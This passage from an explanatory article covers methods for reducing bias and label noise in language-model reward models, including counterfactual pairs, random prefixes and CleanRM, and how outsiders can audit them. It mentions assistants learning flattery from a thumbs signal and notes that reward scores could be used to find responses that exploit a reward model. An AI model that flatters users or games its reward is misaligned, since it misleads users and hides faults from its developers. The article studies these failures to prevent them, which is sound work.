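Developers can try to reduce a learned bias by changing the training data. For length bias, the simplest change is to balance the comparisons so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones. When Singhal and colleagues did this, the correlation between score and length on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model may have learned little besides length, or balancing may have discarded useful comparisons. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation at all. A form of data augmentation worked better, reducing the correlation on WebGPT to 0.35 without lowering accuracy.

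Training on counterfactual pairs is a more selective correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response showed a given bias, had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to score the chosen response above the altered one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Because the feature was always added to the rejected response, the new pairs taught the reward model to penalise lists that people find useful.

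Kumar and colleagues avoided this by making the feature irrelevant instead of bad. They made three copies of each comparison, added randomly chosen prefixes to both responses and kept the original label, so a prefix no longer predicted the winner. The prefixes then affected accuracy much less, and accuracy without prefixes stayed close to its original level. Training with prefixes about race also gave some protection against prefixes about gender.

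Wrong labels need another approach, because nobody knows which ones are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to estimate how likely each of the others is to be mistaken. The method applies to yes-or-no ratings of single responses, such as likes, and not to comparisons. For a response $x$, let $\mu$ be the chance that a truly good response gets a 0 and $\nu$ the chance that a truly bad one gets a 1. An observed label $r$ then becomes

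$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.2$, a label of 1 becomes 1.14 and a label of 0 becomes −0.29. Truly good responses get a 1 nine times out of ten, so their corrected labels average $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29 = 1$, and those of truly bad responses average 0. CleanRM chooses $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response so that the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar responses. It then corrects the training loss in the same way. If the estimates of $\mu$ and $\nu$ are right, this removes the effect of the label errors on average.

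To test CleanRM, a method for correcting corrupted labels, the researchers kept 5% of the labels in three datasets clean and corrupted the rest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of these datasets, the reward model trained with CleanRM explained 80% of the variation in the clean test labels, compared with 77% for the best rival method and 65% without correction. They then used these reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. Its safety score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, was 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with the best rival and 0.665 without correction.

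These experiments used artificial errors, which a model generated from its own predictions. Pan and colleagues also assume that every response has one true label. In their example of noise, some annotators prefer a practical reply and others a comforting one, but this could equally be a real difference in what people want. The correction would treat the comforting preference as a mistake. It also doesn't remove any bias that the trusted labelers share.

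Most of these repairs start from a fault that someone has already identified. Developers can write preference pairs about jargon because they suspect it is a problem, but nobody would have thought to write pairs about goblins.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a reward model can run the tests for jargon, prefixes and single words. Singhal, Bharadwaj, Kumar and Christian, each with colleagues, studied reward models that were open or that they had trained themselves. Of the audits above, only Sharma and colleagues' work on Claude 2 examined a reward model behind a major commercial assistant, and all its authors either worked at Anthropic when they published it or had done the work with the company.

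NVIDIA had openly released the 340-billion-parameter reward model that Frick and colleagues tested in 2024, so Christian and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote in 2025 that no major laboratory had done so. But findings about open reward models may not carry over to private ones, which differ in their base models, training data and size. Studies of public preference data have the same limitation.

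Outsiders can study a finished assistant, but its behaviour reflects its fine-tuning examples, its instructions and every reward used in training. ChatGPT's users noticed both the flattery and the goblins, but they couldn't have traced the flattery to a thumbs signal they didn't know about, and finding the source of the goblins required access to responses and scores from inside the training process. If a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning, outsiders can calculate an implied reward from the change in the model's output probabilities, much as Christian and colleagues did for Gemma and Llama. This implied reward combines the effects of all the training between the two versions, so outsiders can't use it to tell a bad reward from a good one that was given too much or too little weight.

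A company could allow more checking without publishing its reward model's weights. The paired tests need only scores, which the company could give auditors through a restricted service. Unlimited access would be riskier, because anyone could use the scores to search for responses that exploit the reward model or to train a competing model. Auditors would also need to know how the company combines its reward signals, since testing each signal separately would have missed the problem OpenAI described in GPT-4o.
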